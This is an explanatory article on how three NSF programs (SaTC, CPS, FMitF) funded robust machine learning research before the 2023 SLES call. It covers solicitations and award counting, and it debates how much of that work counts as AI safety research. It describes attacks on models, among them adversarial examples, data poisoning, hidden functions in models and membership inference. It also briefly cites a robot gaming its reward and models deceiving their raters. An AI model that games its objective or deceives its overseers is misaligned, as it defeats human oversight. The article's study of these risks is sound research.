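# NSF cybersecurity, cyber-physical systems and formal methods grants for robust machine learning

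## What the three NSF programs are and how their grants work

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities outside medicine. It does this mostly through grants, which it awards through many programs, each with its own subject and staff. Three of these programs matter for the history of robust machine learning, which is machine learning that keeps working when someone attacks it or when conditions change. Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is NSF's main cybersecurity and privacy program. Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) covers systems, such as vehicles and medical devices, in which computers control physical processes. Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) pairs researchers who prove properties of software with researchers in other areas of computing.

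None of these three core programs began as an AI program, but they funded work on attacks against machine learning, proofs about neural networks and safe control with learned components before NSF issued its first call devoted to AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), in 2023. How much of the earlier work counts as AI safety research depends partly on the definition of the term and partly on how NSF awards and records its grants.

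### Three ideas from the research

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, a forger might add a few faint pen marks to a 1 on a handwritten check so that a phone app that reads check amounts sees a 7, while a bank teller still sees a 1. Random smudges would rarely do this, so the forger has to find marks, by trial or by calculation, that change this particular model's answer.

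Suppose the bank wants to know that no such marks exist for a given check. Testing will not settle it. A small scan of one digit, 28 pixels on each side, has 784 pixels. If the forger can leave each pixel alone, darken it a little or lighten it a little, there are 3^784 possible scans, or about 10^374. Neural network verification replaces the test with a proof by computation that the network's outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a given set. (A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic, with numbers that come from training on data.) Write f(x) for the digit that the network reads in scan x, and let ε be the largest change that the forger can make to any one pixel. The property to prove is then:

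f(x′) = f(x) for every scan x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

A verification program may find a proof, find a scan that breaks the property, or stop without an answer. A proof covers only the scan and the set of changes the program analyzed. If the forger tilts the check by ten degrees, many pixels change by more than ε, and the proof no longer applies.

A learning-enabled component learns its behavior from data, instead of following rules written by an engineer, and operates as part of a larger system. In a car's automatic emergency braking system, for example, the pedestrian detector is typically a trained neural network, while the brakes and the software that calculates stopping distance are conventionally engineered. Safety depends on whether the car stops in time. The detector can miss a person for a tenth of a second without causing harm, and it can also identify a person correctly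 but too late. Research on such components therefore has to address the whole system as well as the neural network.

### From solicitation to award

An NSF grant usually starts with a solicitation, a numbered call for proposals that sets a program's topics, budgets and conditions. NSF 19-603, the 2019 solicitation *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, describes the whole procedure.

A researcher, whom NSF calls the principal investigator, writes a proposal, and their university submits it. Under the 2019 SaTC rules, only US universities, colleges and nonprofit research organizations could apply, and nobody whose main job was at a for-profit company could lead a project. The program therefore mostly could not fund safety research inside the companies that build AI systems.

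A program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, then takes charge of the proposal and picks the reviewers, usually three to ten experts from outside the agency. The reviewers may work separately or meet as a panel. They judge every proposal on two criteria, "intellectual merit" (its potential to advance knowledge) and "broader impacts" (its potential to benefit society). Each reviewer submits a rating with written comments.

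The reviewers only advise the program officer, who considers their reviews and recommends an award or a refusal to the division director. The director acts on that recommendation, and NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. A separate office then checks the business side, and only a grants officer in that office can commit the government's money. This process lets a program take up a new subject without changing its call, provided that researchers propose it, reviewers like it and it fits the general description.

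After making an award, NSF posts a public record with the title, investigators, university, dates, amount and an abstract. It keeps the reviews confidential and publishes no record of rejected proposals. Anyone who wants to know what NSF paid for therefore relies heavily on the abstracts, but these describe what a team planned to do, because NSF publishes them when the work has hardly begun. At the end of a project, the investigator must also file a public outcomes report, which NSF posts without changes.

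### Where the programs came from

SaTC has the longest line of predecessors of the three programs. In 2004 NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) issued a call for proposals named *Cyber Trust*. Its successor was Trustworthy Computing, which covered reliability, security, privacy and usability. In *CISE Cross-Cutting Programs*, the call for fiscal years 2009 and 2010, NSF planned up to 50 Trustworthy Computing awards a year, with up to $45 million to pay for them.

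SaTC replaced Trustworthy Computing in fiscal year 2012. Its first call, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)* (NSF 12-503), names the older program as its origin. CCC Blog's *NSF Holds Secure and Trustworthy Computing (SaTC) Webinar* (2011) reported that NSF's support for cybersecurity research reached beyond CISE for the first time, to the social sciences, mathematics and physics, and the office for research computing infrastructure. The engineering and education directorates joined a year later, according to Marzullo (2012) in *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) and Federal Cybersecurity Strategic Plan*. NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2017 still named CISE as the leader of the agency-wide effort. According to NSF, the program had supported nearly 3,000 projects with about $1 billion by its tenth anniversary. A December 2024 call renamed it Security, Privacy, and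 Trust in Cyberspace.

CPS grew out of control engineering and embedded software, which runs inside machines such as cars and pacemakers. CISE already had a smaller program called Embedded and Hybrid Systems, under the program director Helen Gill. A hybrid system combines digital control, which changes in steps, with physical processes, which change continuously. NSF's description of that program includes the design, analysis and certification of dependable embedded software. Workshops on medical devices, aviation and cars followed from 2005. *Cyber-Physical Systems Initiative* (Branicky, Gill and Midkiff, 2008), a set of slides, lists these workshops and describes the challenge to society as building "cyber-physical systems" that people "can bet their lives on." Safety was therefore a concern from the start, though it was the safety of machines in general.

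In August 2007, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology put computing systems connected with the physical world among its highest priorities for federal computing research. CISE and the engineering directorate launched the program together the next year, with NSF's *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (NSF 08-611) as the first call. Gill (2010) reports in *CPS* that the first round produced 58 research awards from 526 research projects, about one in nine, plus one award for a coordinating body. The awards totaled $45 million, including $15.8 million in federal stimulus money.

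When NSF published *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (2019), the education and social science directorates had joined the two founders. Several outside agencies also took part, including the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Highway Administration and the National Institutes of Health. NSF expected to make 35 to 45 CPS awards that year.

FMitF is the newest and by far the smallest of the three programs. The first call, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, had a deadline in May 2018. Only CISE ran the program. Formal methods are techniques from mathematics and logic for stating exactly what a system should do and proving that it does so. NSF had held workshops on them in 2012 and 2015, and the report from the second recommended both basic and applied work on formal methods for cybersecurity.

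According to the second *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* call (NSF 18-596), experts in formal methods and the people who build systems worked largely apart. As a result, many practical systems lacked basic guarantees, and many formal methods rested on assumptions that no real system meets. NSF therefore required each research proposal to have at least one lead investigator from formal methods and at least one from a list of five "fields," which included machine learning. NSF has since archived the program.

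### Project sizes

All three programs sort proposals into classes by budget. The table gives the limits from the 2019 SaTC and CPS calls and from the FMitF call with a target date in January 2019. Each limit applies to a project's total budget, so a Small award of $500,000 over three years comes to less than $170,000 a year, which has to cover the university's overheads as well as the research.

| Program | Class | Total budget | Longest duration |
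|---|---|---|---|
| SaTC | Small | up to $500,000 | 3 years |
| SaTC | Medium | $500,001 to $1.2 million | 4 years |
| CPS | Small | up to $500,000 | 3 years |
| CPS | Medium | $500,001 to $1.2 million | 3 years |
| CPS | Frontier | $1,200,001 to $7 million | 5 years |
| FMitF | Track I (research) | up to $750,000 | 4 years |
| FMitF | Track II (turning research tools into usable ones) | up to $100,000 | 18 months |

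SaTC's largest awards, called Frontier awards, were for teams across several universities. The first SaTC call capped each Frontier project at $10 million over five years, and NSF hoped to fund at least two. In 2019, Frontier awards had a separate call and $15 million in funding.

Most projects are far smaller than Frontier awards. For 2019, NSF expected to make 35 Small and 25 Medium SaTC awards, along with 13 for cybersecurity education. It expected to make about 12 research awards from the FMitF call. According to the SaTC call, a Small project suits one or two investigators with at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. A typical project has a team of about this size and lasts three years. A Frontier award can provide as much money as twenty Small awards, so one decision on a large project can shift a program's yearly total for a subject.

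### One project, several records

Researchers at different universities can apply together in two ways. One university can submit the proposal, receive the whole grant and pass part of it to the others as subawards, in which case NSF has one record. Or each university can submit its own part of a joint proposal. If the proposal succeeds, each receives its own grant, with a separate number and amount but usually the same abstract. The titles of these grants normally contain the words "Collaborative Research." In the first CPS round, for example, Gill lists a Small project under that label on the integrity of networks of physical devices, with investigators at Rutgers and Penn State.

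This means that counting award records can overstate the number of projects. If three universities share a $1.2 million SaTC Medium project equally, the database shows three awards of $400,000, each of which looks like a Small project. Adding up the awards gives the right dollar total, but only if the search has found all three records.

The effect is probably not small. Gill reports 642 proposals but 527 projects in the first CPS round, a difference of about 22 percent. She does not explain the difference, but separate submissions for joint projects would produce one like it. A fair count of projects has to group the records by title first.

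### Which awards count

The end of fiscal year 2022, on September 30, 2022, is a natural cutoff for the count. Until then, NSF had no dedicated call for AI safety research. SLES offered one from 2023, which makes it harder to tell what the older programs would have funded on their own after that.

The date applies to awards, so papers from a Medium project that began in September 2022 belong to the earlier period even if they came out after SLES had made its own grants. A four-year project that began then could run until 2026.

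NSF also funded this kind of research outside SaTC, CPS and FMitF. Robust Intelligence, a long-standing CISE program for artificial intelligence, funded work on machine learning and computer vision. Software and Hardware Foundations, also in CISE, funded research on programming languages and verification, including work by some researchers who applied to FMitF. NSF also makes five-year CAREER awards to faculty members early in their careers, but each applicant applies to a particular program, so a young security researcher's award may well be a SaTC grant. Any total for the three programs alone is a lower bound on what NSF spent on the subject, because it leaves out grants from other programs.

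## How calls for proposals came to include machine learning

Machine learning entered the three programs at different times. NSF named it in the early FMitF calls as one of the areas where formal methods could be useful. NSF first mentioned attacks on machine learning in a SaTC call about seven years after that program began, when it was already funding a large research center on the subject. The change is easiest to follow in SaTC because NSF rewrote that call every year from 2013 to 2019.

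The first two digits of a call's number are the fiscal year in which NSF issued the call, so NSF 19-603 dates from fiscal year 2019.

### SaTC calls from 2013 to 2018

In NSF 13-578, the call for awards in fiscal year 2014, NSF described technical research in a few broad paragraphs. It invited work on theories, algorithms, software, tools and much else, but did not mention machine learning. It referred to learning only when describing attackers, saying that an "intelligent adversary, whether human or software," learns and evolves to get past existing protections. NSF kept the sentence about adversaries in the next two calls.

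NSF 14-599 was very specific about threats to computer chips. It gave several pages to a joint effort with the Semiconductor Research Corporation on chip security. The threats it listed include hardware "Trojans," which are functions that someone secretly adds to a chip during design or manufacture. The usual tests check that a chip does its job, so they may not reveal an added function. A neural network can hide a function in much the same way, but NSF did not list that threat.

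The 2015 call, NSF 15-575, added "big data analytics" to the long list of welcome subjects. It also asked all proposals on trustworthy computing systems to include a threat model (what an attacker knows, can change and wants). The two previous calls had emphasized threat models only for cyber-physical systems. Threat models matter a great deal in research on adversarial examples. For example, a forger who has a copy of the check-reading model can calculate which pen marks will fool it, while a forger who has only the phone app has to experiment.

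Machine learning appeared by name in 2016, when NSF started to list specific topics. Under data analytics and data science, NSF 16-580 invited research that uses machine learning to detect "adversarial and harmful behavior." A project to train a model that detects network break-ins would fit this description well, but it is less obvious that a project on how an intruder could fool that model would fit.

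The data science topic in NSF 17-576 and NSF 18-572 dropped the mention of machine learning, though it still covers data analytics and the secure handling of data. Someone who read only the 2018 call would have had little reason to think that NSF was interested in attacks on learned models.

Researchers could still propose work on robust machine learning, but they had to make the connection to SaTC themselves. From 2016, the intrusion detection topic included attacks on "datasets" and "algorithms," and tampering with a model's training data is an attack on a dataset. The 2017 and 2018 calls also required researchers to evaluate biometric methods against properly defined attack models, which could cover someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face recognition system. NSF also stated each year that its list of topics was not complete.

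### The 2019 call

In 2019, NSF renamed the "Data Science" topic in its SaTC call, NSF 19-603, to "Data Science, Machine Learning (ML), and Artificial Intelligence (AI)" and extended it to cover the "robustness and risks of the methods themselves." Among the SaTC calls from 2013 onward, this is the first to name attacks on machine learning. NSF told applicants that data science was among the topics it had expanded.

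The new text divides the attacks by the stage at which they happen:

- During training, an attacker can use data poisoning, which means planting bad examples in the data. A spammer might set up hundreds of email accounts, send them advertisements and mark every one as "not spam," so that the filter learns to let the advertisements through.
- During deployment, when the model is in use, an attacker can present what NSF called "adversarial instances." These are adversarial examples, like the forged check.
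- NSF gave no example for reuse. One likely case is a company that downloads a free model and adapts it for its own product. If whoever trained the model hid a function in it, the company's product may have that function too.

Model inversion is a privacy attack in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data or the structure of the model. For example, an attacker might recover a rough picture of someone whose photographs were used to train a face recognition model.

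NSF also invited research on two topics besides attacks. One was "forensic and formal methods" for auditing and verifying models, but only where security or privacy is at stake. This brought SaTC close to FMitF, which had already started to fund proofs about software in other areas. The other was the side effects of making models easier to understand. For example, if a bank explains exactly why its model flagged a payment as fraud, honest customers benefit, but a thief can also learn what to change next time.

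Machine learning also appears in other parts of the 2019 call. The cryptography topic includes ways for several parties to train a model on their data without pooling it, and the privacy topic mentions applications of machine learning. Social scientists could use machine learning to study how people behave online.

Listing a topic in a SaTC call only invites researchers to apply, and does not show how much money NSF meant to spend on it. NSF expected to spend $53 million a year through this call, not counting Frontier awards, but it did not divide that sum among the 16 research topics.

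Naming a topic had a modest practical effect. SaTC applicants had to choose and justify keywords for their proposals, and by 2021 NSF's keywords roughly matched its topics. A researcher studying adversarial examples could now pick a category that clearly included the work, without having to present it as intrusion detection or data analytics.

### From membership inference to generative AI

NSF 22-517, posted in October 2021, had a shorter and slightly broader text on machine learning. It still covered training, deployment and reuse but dropped the examples in brackets. The list of privacy risks now included membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. This alone can do harm, because if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, an attacker who learns that a man's record was in the data also learns that he has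 HIV.

The 2021 call also changed what every research proposal had to explain. In 2019 NSF had asked for a threat model "if appropriate." In 2021 it asked for a threat model or a "specific risk" to privacy, security or trustworthy cyberspace. This made the requirement slightly easier to meet for projects in which the danger does not come from one well-defined attacker. For example, a company might publish data without realizing that readers can identify people in it.

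The next call, NSF 24-504, repeated the topic almost word for word and added one sentence on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or computer code. NSF was interested in using these systems to improve security, in the risks they pose to security, and in how secure they are themselves. A project might use a language model to find bugs in software, study how criminals use one to write phishing emails, or try to stop outsiders from tricking a company's chatbot into revealing private files. Only the last is research on robust machine learning in the sense that the 2019 call introduced.

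NSF then reorganized the whole program in its December 2024 call, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* (NSF 25-515). It replaced the 16 topics with five broad ones, including "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence." The first example under that topic is adversarial machine learning and other attacks on AI systems. The others are attackers' use of AI, the responsible use of AI against attacks, and machine learning that preserves privacy. NSF also cited the federal government's 2023 strategic plan for AI research, which it summarized as treating AI as a powerful technology that people need to apply in a "trustworthy and safe manner."

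Machine learning went from being part of one of sixteen topics to being one of five, a clear rise in status. The topics overlap and NSF still sets no amount for any of them, so the change does not show that machine learning's share of the budget rose from 6 percent to 20 percent. Much of the research under the new heading could also be about using AI to defend ordinary computers.

NSF's limits on attack research could matter more to people who study adversarial examples. From 2016 NSF discouraged projects that focused mainly on "offensive techniques" that could harm existing computer infrastructure. In the SaTC 2.0 call it excluded projects that focus mainly on offensive techniques, especially those that could cause such harm. Much of the research on adversarial examples involves inventing better attacks, because a defense can't be trusted until someone has seriously tried to break it. A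 team can still develop attacks under SaTC 2.0 if they are a step toward a defense or a general understanding of the weakness. NSF also prefers security research that holds up against "strong, adaptive attackers," which gives a team a good reason to attack its own defense.

### Whether the research or the wording came first

SaTC funded at least one very large project on robust machine learning before its 2019 call added a section on attacks. EnterpriseTech's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018) reported that NSF announced 225 new SaTC projects, worth $78.2 million in total, on October 24, 2018. They included a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which received $10 million over five years, or about an eighth of the money. NSF led its announcement with this Frontier award.

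The center probably applied under the 2017 call, although the announcement does not specify the call. In the 2017 call, NSF planned to make one or two Frontier awards of $5 million to $10 million in fiscal year 2018, while the 2018 call covered only Small and Medium projects. If the center did apply under the 2017 call, NSF's biggest investment in the subject up to then came from a call whose data science topic did not mention machine learning.

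I think the size limits were probably a bigger obstacle for such a center than the list of topics. 

From 2014 to 2016, applicants to NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) program could request at most about $3 million, so researchers could not have applied for a $10 million center on any subject. In its budget request for fiscal year 2018, NSF announced a revised SaTC call that would again include Frontier projects.

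Before applying for a Frontier award, teams also had to contact a program officer, Nina Amla, to discuss whether their project was suitable, so a team with an idea that was not on the list could find out whether NSF was interested. Amla was one of the program officers for the 2019 call, so when NSF rewrote the topics, its staff included at least one person who knew what the Frontier applicants wanted to study.

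The center did not necessarily cause the new wording, since both may reflect researchers' growing interest in adversarial examples. But given the order of events, the 2019 wording cannot have brought the subject into SaTC. It may still have attracted more applicants, though outsiders cannot easily check this without seeing the rejected proposals.

### Machine learning in FMitF and CPS

FMitF, by contrast, invited proposals on machine learning before it had funded much work on the subject, at least within the program. It already listed machine learning among its five "fields" in 2018, when it had made hardly any awards.

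A team proposing a project on neural networks needed a property that someone could state exactly, such as "the controller never tells the car to speed up when the distance to the car ahead is below ten meters." The team did not need to imagine an attacker. In later calls, NSF opened the program to all areas of computing and stopped singling out machine learning, but researchers in the area could still apply.

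The CPS program came to include machine learning through control engineering. Later CPS calls listed learning for control, autonomy and verification among the program's core research areas. Learning for control means that a controller improves from data, sometimes while the machine is running. A drone might learn how its propellers behave in strong wind and adjust its steering to match. An engineer can analyze a fixed controller once, before takeoff, but that analysis goes out of date if the controller keeps changing, so learning and verification are closely connected in this program.

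### How the programs divide the work

SaTC has also long covered attacks on physical systems. As early as the 2013 call, NSF asked applicants with such projects to be specific about the threat model and how sophisticated the attackers would be. A project on stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign could reasonably go to SaTC or CPS, depending on whether its main contribution is to security or driving.

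NSF distinguished SaTC from other programs more clearly in the SaTC 2.0 call. It encourages teams to consider other programs, including FMitF, CPS and CISE's core programs, if their project is mainly about reliability or resilience in general and has no "malicious or deceptive threats." It gives similar advice to teams whose work applies well-understood security ideas to one particular area. FMitF excludes defenses against specific attacks. A method for removing poisoned examples from training data therefore belongs in SaTC, while a general method for proving that a network behaves correctly fits FMitF better.

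Research on failures without an attacker is harder to place. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to find tumors in scans and then buys a new scanner. The new images are slightly brighter, and the network begins to miss tumors it would have found before, so patients could die even though nobody attacked the system. This is called distribution shift: the data a model is used on differs from the data it learned from.

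The team could try several programs:

- SaTC 2.0 is a poor fit. A research proposal has to describe a specific risk, malicious intent or a threat scenario, and the new scanner is arguably a specific risk. But NSF's definition of trust in this call puts particular weight on malicious intent, and its advice is to take projects without it elsewhere.
- FMitF would suit the project if the team could state what may change. It might try to prove that no increase in brightness up to 20 percent alters the network's answer. This only helps if the team knows in advance how the new scans will differ, and often nobody does.
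- CPS would make sense if the network controlled a machine, such as one that aims a beam of radiation at the tumor. A network that only gives advice to a doctor is a less natural candidate.
- CISE's core programs, such as Robust Intelligence, require neither an attacker nor a physical machine. They are the most natural place for the project as it stands.

Before 2023, none of the three core programs was an obvious fit for a researcher who wanted to study distribution shift for its own sake, unless the project also involved a proof or a physical system. SLES became another option that year.

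The mathematics often does not depend on whether there is an attacker. If a team proves that small changes in brightness cannot alter the network's answer, the proof holds whether the change comes from a new scanner or from someone who edits scans to commit insurance fraud. The team could propose this work to SaTC by describing the fraud, or to FMitF without mentioning it. The program that funded a project is therefore only a rough guide to what the research is useful for, and a SaTC abstract may feature an attacker partly because NSF asked for one.

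### Where the programs stand now

As of June 2026, NSF still listed the SaTC 2.0 call as active, with target dates on the last Monday of every September and January. NSF has paused education proposals, although the call provides for about 15 education awards and 60 research awards. The table shows what NSF expected to spend under this call and three earlier ones.

| Call | Expected awards | Expected funding |
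|---|---|---|
| NSF 13-578 | 73 | up to $74.5 million for fiscal year 2014, including two Frontier awards |
| NSF 19-603 | 73 | $53 million a year, plus $15 million for Frontier awards under a separate call |
| NSF 22-517 | 90 | $69 million a year |
| NSF 25-515 | 75 | $60 million a year |

The current figure is 13 percent lower than the 2021 figure, before adjusting for inflation. AI has gained a more prominent place in a program with less planned spending. All these amounts are plans made before any proposals arrive, and they depend on how much money NSF receives. The engineering directorate, which supported SaTC for more than a decade, does not sponsor the new call.

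CPS also continues, with a two-track call in 2025. NSF has archived the last FMitF call, NSF 24-509, and the program no longer takes proposals. In the SaTC 2.0 call, NSF still recommends FMitF, among other programs, to researchers whose work involves no attacker.

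## Three views on how much AI safety work the programs funded

There are at least three ways to read the grants that SaTC, CPS and FMitF made before SLES. On the relabeling view, NSF was already funding AI safety research under other names. On the security view, NSF funded work on security and software correctness, which only partly overlap with AI safety. On the workforce view, the projects' topics matter less than the people they trained and the tools and testing habits those people took to later work.

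All three views are reconstructions. Researchers have argued for most of their steps, but they were writing about academic AI research in general rather than these NSF programs.

### The relabeling view: safety research under other names

The first argument for this view is that two of the problems safety researchers wanted solved are close to NSF's interests in CPS. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five problems in preventing accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design, and illustrates each with an office cleaning robot. The two close to CPS are safe exploration and distribution shift. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without trying anything disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distribution shift can cause harm as well, as when a robot that learned its job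 on factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office. One remedy the paper mentions comes from control engineering and lets the machine do only things from which a known, cautious controller could still bring it back to safety.

A second agenda is even closer to the NSF programs. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue what people value) and systemic safety (protecting the setting in which people use them). They asked for better proofs of robustness to adversarial examples, ways to find functions that someone has hidden in a model, and machine learning that detects cyberattacks. Much of this could appear in a SaTC call for proposals.

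They also explained why a problem from security matters for alignment. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want from a model, so they train one network to score the behavior of another, which learns to get high scores. This training tends to find any mistakes the scoring network makes, much as the forger finds pen marks that fool the check reader. The scoring network therefore has to withstand a search for its errors, even though no criminal is involved. If this is right, research on adversarial examples bears on one of the central problems of alignment, even when the researchers only had forgers in mind.

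The table matches problems from the two agendas with the closest of the three core programs.

| Problem | Who listed it | Closest program before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Amodei and colleagues | CPS |
| Distribution shift | both | none, unless the project involved a proof or a physical system |
| Gaming a badly chosen goal | both | none |
| Supervising work that people can seldom afford to check | Amodei and colleagues | none |
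| Adversarial examples | Hendrycks and colleagues | SaTC, or FMitF for general proofs |
| Functions hidden in a model | Hendrycks and colleagues | SaTC |
| Machine learning that detects cyberattacks | Hendrycks and colleagues | SaTC |
| Deceptive behavior and unexpected dangerous abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | none |

The 2021 agenda supports the relabeling view much more than the 2016 one does. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed security, privacy and fairness as related problems, separate from their own five. They praised the cyber-physical systems community's proof that an aircraft collision avoidance system works, but wrote that the community's research "has not focused much on modern machine learning systems," for which such proofs are often not feasible. That description was fair at the time, but later CPS and FMitF awards may have made it out of date.

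Distribution shift complicates this view. It is on both lists, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) calls it "inherently linked to AI safety," but it was one of the harder subjects to fit into the three programs. The same paper criticizes earlier researchers for treating the link as an informal analogy without working out how the definitions relate. Even when two problems share a topic, then, researchers still have to show that a result on one helps with the other.

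The most direct statement of the relabeling view is an essay from 2020, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. It appeared on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported a lot of AI safety research. The writer, a PhD student, was interested in controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He or she argued that academics do a great deal of "de facto AI safety work," and estimated the relevant share of academic AI research, SR, with a formula:

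SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of research that makes AI more capable, and CS is the part of C that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of research aimed at short-term safety, and SL is the part of S that also helps with long-term safety, by which the writer means controlling AGI.

Suppose that C is 90 percent, CS is 10 percent, S is 5 percent and SL is 20 percent. SR is then 2.8 percent. The essay estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. If there are 90,000, the relevant work is equivalent to that of about 2,500 people. The writer then assumes that such work is 80 percent less useful than research aimed directly at AGI, which reduces the figure to about 500. This would still be several times the number of people who then worked on AGI safety full time, if the writer's count of 37 full-time researchers on one specialist forum is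 a reasonable guide to the total.

But both terms in the formula contain SL, so if SL is 2 percent instead of 20, the 500 people become 50. For a set of grants that are all about short-term safety, C is zero and S is one, so the formula reduces to SR = SL. For NSF's robustness grants, the result is therefore just whatever someone already believed about how well the work carries over. The writer acknowledged this sort of problem, claiming high confidence that academia contributes something notable but low confidence in the particular numbers.

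### The security view: a partial overlap

Some of the best support for the security view comes from people who study adversarial examples. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed well over fifty papers on defenses and found that nearly all used the same rules. The attacker starts from a random input and may change it by at most a small amount, the ε of the check example. Gilmer and colleagues called these setups "toy games" and could not find a real system where an attacker would have to follow these rules.

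Stop signs were the most popular justification at the time. Instead of calculating a subtle pattern of changes to a sign, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash could put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. Check forgery has a similar weakness. If a bank teller later compares the image with the payment, a subtly altered check will reveal the fraud, so an old-fashioned forgery that also fools the teller may work better.

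Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack," in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make a model slightly less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. If a defense raises the error rate from 1 percent to 5 percent, an attacker needs about 20 tries on average instead of 100.

They tested this on the best defense for handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they changed only the background of the image, by as much as they liked, the defended model got every digit wrong, although a person could still read them all. A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's inner workings and took a median of six tries.

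Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed with part of this. He had helped introduce the small-change rule as a toy problem that would be easy to score, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to the paper, they had not yet done so. But he thought the raw error rate was the wrong measure for security, because it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. How much accuracy to give up for a defense depends on how often attacks occur. In one comparison, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind supplied at least 7.1 percent of the inputs. Goodfellow also thought that studying small changes can be useful basic research into how networks fail.

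The critique doesn't cover all the relevant SaTC work. Gilmer and colleagues exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, where the attackers are real and the rules for what they can do make sense. They mainly advised researchers to state a realistic threat model, which NSF already asked SaTC applicants to do where appropriate. They also asked whether the research improved security, not whether it helped with AI safety. If they are right, some of the work on small changes to inputs was poor security research as well.

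The security view needs a further step, because even excellent security research could miss the failures that safety researchers fear most. The cleaning robot, for example, may switch off its own camera if it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess. Nobody has altered its inputs, and it has learned its task perfectly well, but its designers chose the wrong task. Amodei and colleagues noted that a wrong objective can lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data." A proof doesn't help much either, since it shows only that a network has the property someone wrote down. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about models that learn to deceive the people who rate them, and such a model could pass every test of robustness to small input changes.

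Commenters on the 2020 essay made a more general version of this argument. One, named Buck, wrote that AI alignment "probably requires really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with its core problems. He gave the essay about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. Another compared the situation to animal welfare, writing that thousands of academics study animals and some of their findings are relevant, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention.

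People in the AI safety community raised the same worry when they discussed whether to press NSF to fund the subject. Some feared vague grants that would carry the field's name without helping it. NSF addressed one form of this problem in SLES. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement of the program, notes that the call excludes projects that improve safety mainly as a "downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy.

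This only partly supports the security view. NSF distinguished safety from general performance, and robustness falls under safety. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* says in its program summary that safety requires systems to be "robust to extreme events" and also requires monitoring for unsafe behavior. A good SaTC project on robustness might well have qualified.

### The workforce view: people, tools and testing habits

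Even if few of the results carry over, the grants could still have mattered through the people they funded. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* observed that groups focused on AI safety had too few people who could mentor junior researchers, while universities had many. *The role of academia in AI safety* similarly argues that universities provide mentoring and that publishing provides quick feedback.

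NSF grants pay for this kind of training. If each project had at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, the Small SaTC awards planned for 2019 alone would support 35 or more junior researchers, although only some would work on machine learning.

By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than reported. One lesson for testing was to look for what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. Suppose a team reports that its model withstands 60 percent of attacks by someone who can see all its inner workings, but 50 percent of attacks by someone who can only submit inputs. The first attacker can do everything the second can, so should never do worse. The team must have designed the first attack badly, so the 60 percent figure is not a reliable measure of the model's robustness.

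This habit does seem to have carried over. Nicholas Carlini helped break those 18 defenses and later co-wrote the 2021 safety agenda. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that researchers who build detectors for hidden functions also act as attackers, planting such functions in models to see whether the detectors find them. This applies the same way of testing to a different problem. Carlini's example shows how one person can move methods between fields, though it would take award records to show which programs, if any, paid for the work.

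The workforce view faces some good objections. Buck had the impression that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers without very good ideas about long-term alignment, so adding senior academics may not improve guidance. Another commenter thought a well-developed field helps with related problems but is unlikely to solve a hard problem that nobody in it is concentrating on.

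The view is also hard to refute, because almost any computer science grant trains somebody. Some students on robustness projects presumably went on to make AI more capable rather than safer. Crediting SaTC, CPS and FMitF in particular would require evidence that their students took up safety research more often than similar students on other grants, or brought skills the others lacked.

### Three definitions of "safety-relevant"

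The three views disagree partly because their holders define safety differently. There are three reasonable definitions for counting safety-relevant grants. The sample abstracts below are not from real awards. The one for the narrow definition is invented, and the other two are based on examples in *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of NSF's AI grants.

- **Narrow:** research aimed at severe failures of advanced AI. A sample abstract would propose to train a language model on the approval of human raters and to test whether it learns to hide its mistakes from them. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that contributed $5 million to SLES, filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which is close to this definition.
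- **Middle:** research aimed at making learned systems dependable. A sample abstract would propose new kinds of training data, so that a vision model picks up patterns that hold everywhere and not accidental ones. A model might otherwise learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, and miss a cow on a beach.
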